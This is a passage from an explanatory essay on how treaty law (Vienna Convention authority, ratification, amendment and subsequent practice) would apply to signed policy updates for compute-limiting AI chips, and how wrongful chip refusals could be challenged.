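Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can conclude treaties without special authorisation. Under Article 7, other officials normally need a document called full powers, unless the states' practice shows they intended to do without one. A technical agency that holds a signing key would usually have no such authority. If the agency signs without authority, its signature has no legal effect unless its government later confirms it. The same applies to a signature made with a stolen key, although the chips would still accept it.

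Article 11 also lets states express consent by any means they agree on, so a treaty could give an agency's signature legal force. To avoid accidental amendments, the treaty should list what each agency may approve. Each signed message could state its intended legal effect, such as "security patch only". This matters because, under Article 47, a government can rely on a limit to its representative's authority to consent only if it told the other states about the limit before the representative consented.

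#### What does ratification require?

In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty before it can be ratified, though presidents also make many international agreements without this vote. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements, and a 1990 law applies the same procedures to amending them. Neither procedure would suit quarterly updates, so the legislature would have to approve a range of future changes when it approved the treaty.

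A court may still refuse to treat such changes as domestic law. After ratification, the parties to the Montreal Protocol made decisions about exemptions for a pesticide. In 2006, an American appeals court held that American courts could not enforce these decisions as law, partly because doing so would raise constitutional doubts about delegating lawmaking to an international body. An American AI company could make a similar argument against a stricter policy, but its chips would apply the policy while the case continued.

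Domestic objections rarely release a state from its obligations to other states. Under Article 46 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can use domestic law to invalidate its consent only if that consent obviously violated a fundamental domestic rule about making treaties. An update could therefore bind a country internationally even if its own courts would not enforce it.

#### What about a state that refuses to sign?

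Under Article 40, all parties may take part in negotiating an amendment, and it binds only those that accept it. Article 41 lets some parties change the treaty among themselves, but only if the change doesn't affect the other parties' rights.

These rules assume that a state which rejects an amendment can carry on as before. But if a policy needs signatures from only four of five states, states A, B, C and D can change the code on every governed chip, including E's. E is still legally bound by its old obligations, but its chips apply the new ones. Treaty members without a signing key are in the same position. Unless the treaty expressly authorises such majority changes, each one could start a legal dispute.

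### Do repeated updates become part of the law?

A series of signed policy updates might also change how lawyers read the treaty. The UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2018), which contains the International Law Commission's final conclusions on the subject, gives later practice more weight if it is clear, specific and repeated. If the states signed an update every three months for five years, and all 20 policies added successive training runs together, this would be good evidence that the parties read the limit that way.

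Changing the treaty through practice is much harder. Under the conclusions, states are presumed to intend to interpret a treaty, not amend it, and amendment through practice is not generally recognized. The International Law Commission proposed a rule allowing it in the 1960s, but states voted 53 to 15, with 26 abstentions, to delete it. The European Court of Human Rights has been more willing to accept such amendments, finding that the near-universal abolition of the death penalty strongly indicated that states had amended an exception in the European Convention on Human Rights. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, by contrast, has rejected interpretations that would modify a treaty obligation. The effect of practice depends heavily on the treaty itself, so an AI treaty should state what effect its updates have.

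Later practice must also show that all the parties agree. In a 2014 case on Japanese whaling, which Filho quotes, the ICJ declined to treat resolutions of the International Whaling Commission as evidence of such an agreement, because many had passed without Japan's support. An update that E refused to sign would face the same objection. But silence can count as acceptance when the circumstances call for a reaction. If E's data centres ran the new policy for years and its government never protested, the other states could argue that E had accepted it, so E would be wise to object in writing to each update it disagreed with.

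The effect of silence also depends on who issues the update. Under the UN General Assembly text, nobody should presume that a state accepts a statement by a treaty's independent experts just because the state didn't respond. This protection may not apply if national agencies sign the policy, because their actions can count as the state's own practice.

There is a reasonable case for treating signed updates as interpretation of the treaty. Each one is dated, precise and clearly linked to the states that approved it, which makes it better evidence than most diplomatic practice. Treating them this way would also keep the treaty's legal meaning close to the rules that chip owners follow. Zarbiyev (2024) notes that the International Law Commission has described later interpretive agreements as authentic interpretations that become part of how a treaty must be read, though the Vienna rules don't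 explain why such agreements should be conclusive.

The main objection is that an agency may approve an update without considering its legal meaning. Engineers could sign 20 policies that all contain the swapped weights, and A could then claim that the parties had agreed to them. Governments could also bypass their legislatures by putting major changes into code. The International Law Commission says this concern has become more important since states debated the proposed rule in the 1960s. If every signature might change the treaty, lawyers would also have to review urgent security patches before anyone could sign them.

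A safer default would be that updates do not change how the treaty is interpreted unless the governments also sign a short statement, in ordinary language, of the reading they have adopted. Engineers could then fix bugs quickly, and a repeated mistake would not gradually become law.

### The chip acts before anyone can argue

A governor can refuse a run in a fraction of a second, but officials may need months to decide whether the refusal was lawful. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about AI agents in *Law at the Speed of AI*, arguing that courts answer legal questions slowly and only after the event. Amending the treaty could take even longer. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) note in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* that the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency took three years to negotiate and another year to enter into force.

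Critics of rule by code object that it takes away time for argument. Coppola cites the legal scholar Laurence Diver, who warns that software applies rules without the room for interpretation that legal texts leave. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) explains that courts can also refuse to apply a rule when the result would be absurd. A governor, by contrast, would block both a hospital's emergency work and a secret weapons project if they exceeded the limit.

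Rival states may want some of this rigidity because they don't trust each other's officials to use discretion fairly. But they can keep the rules strict and still make mistakes easier to challenge. Guintchev and colleagues describe a principle that public authorities must give reasons for their decisions so that people can contest them. A governor could follow this principle by sending the owner a signed record of the rule it applied, the operations it counted and the weights it used. In B's case, the record would show a weight of 2 for FP8, which anyone could compare with the annex.

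The panel could also have its own signing key, limited to releasing individual jobs that the chips had wrongly blocked and pausing ones they had wrongly allowed. The panel would not have to wait for five states to approve a new policy, so B's company could resume work within minutes of a ruling. The chips would need to support such orders from the start, and each order should expire after a few weeks so that the panel could not gradually rewrite the treaty through exemptions.
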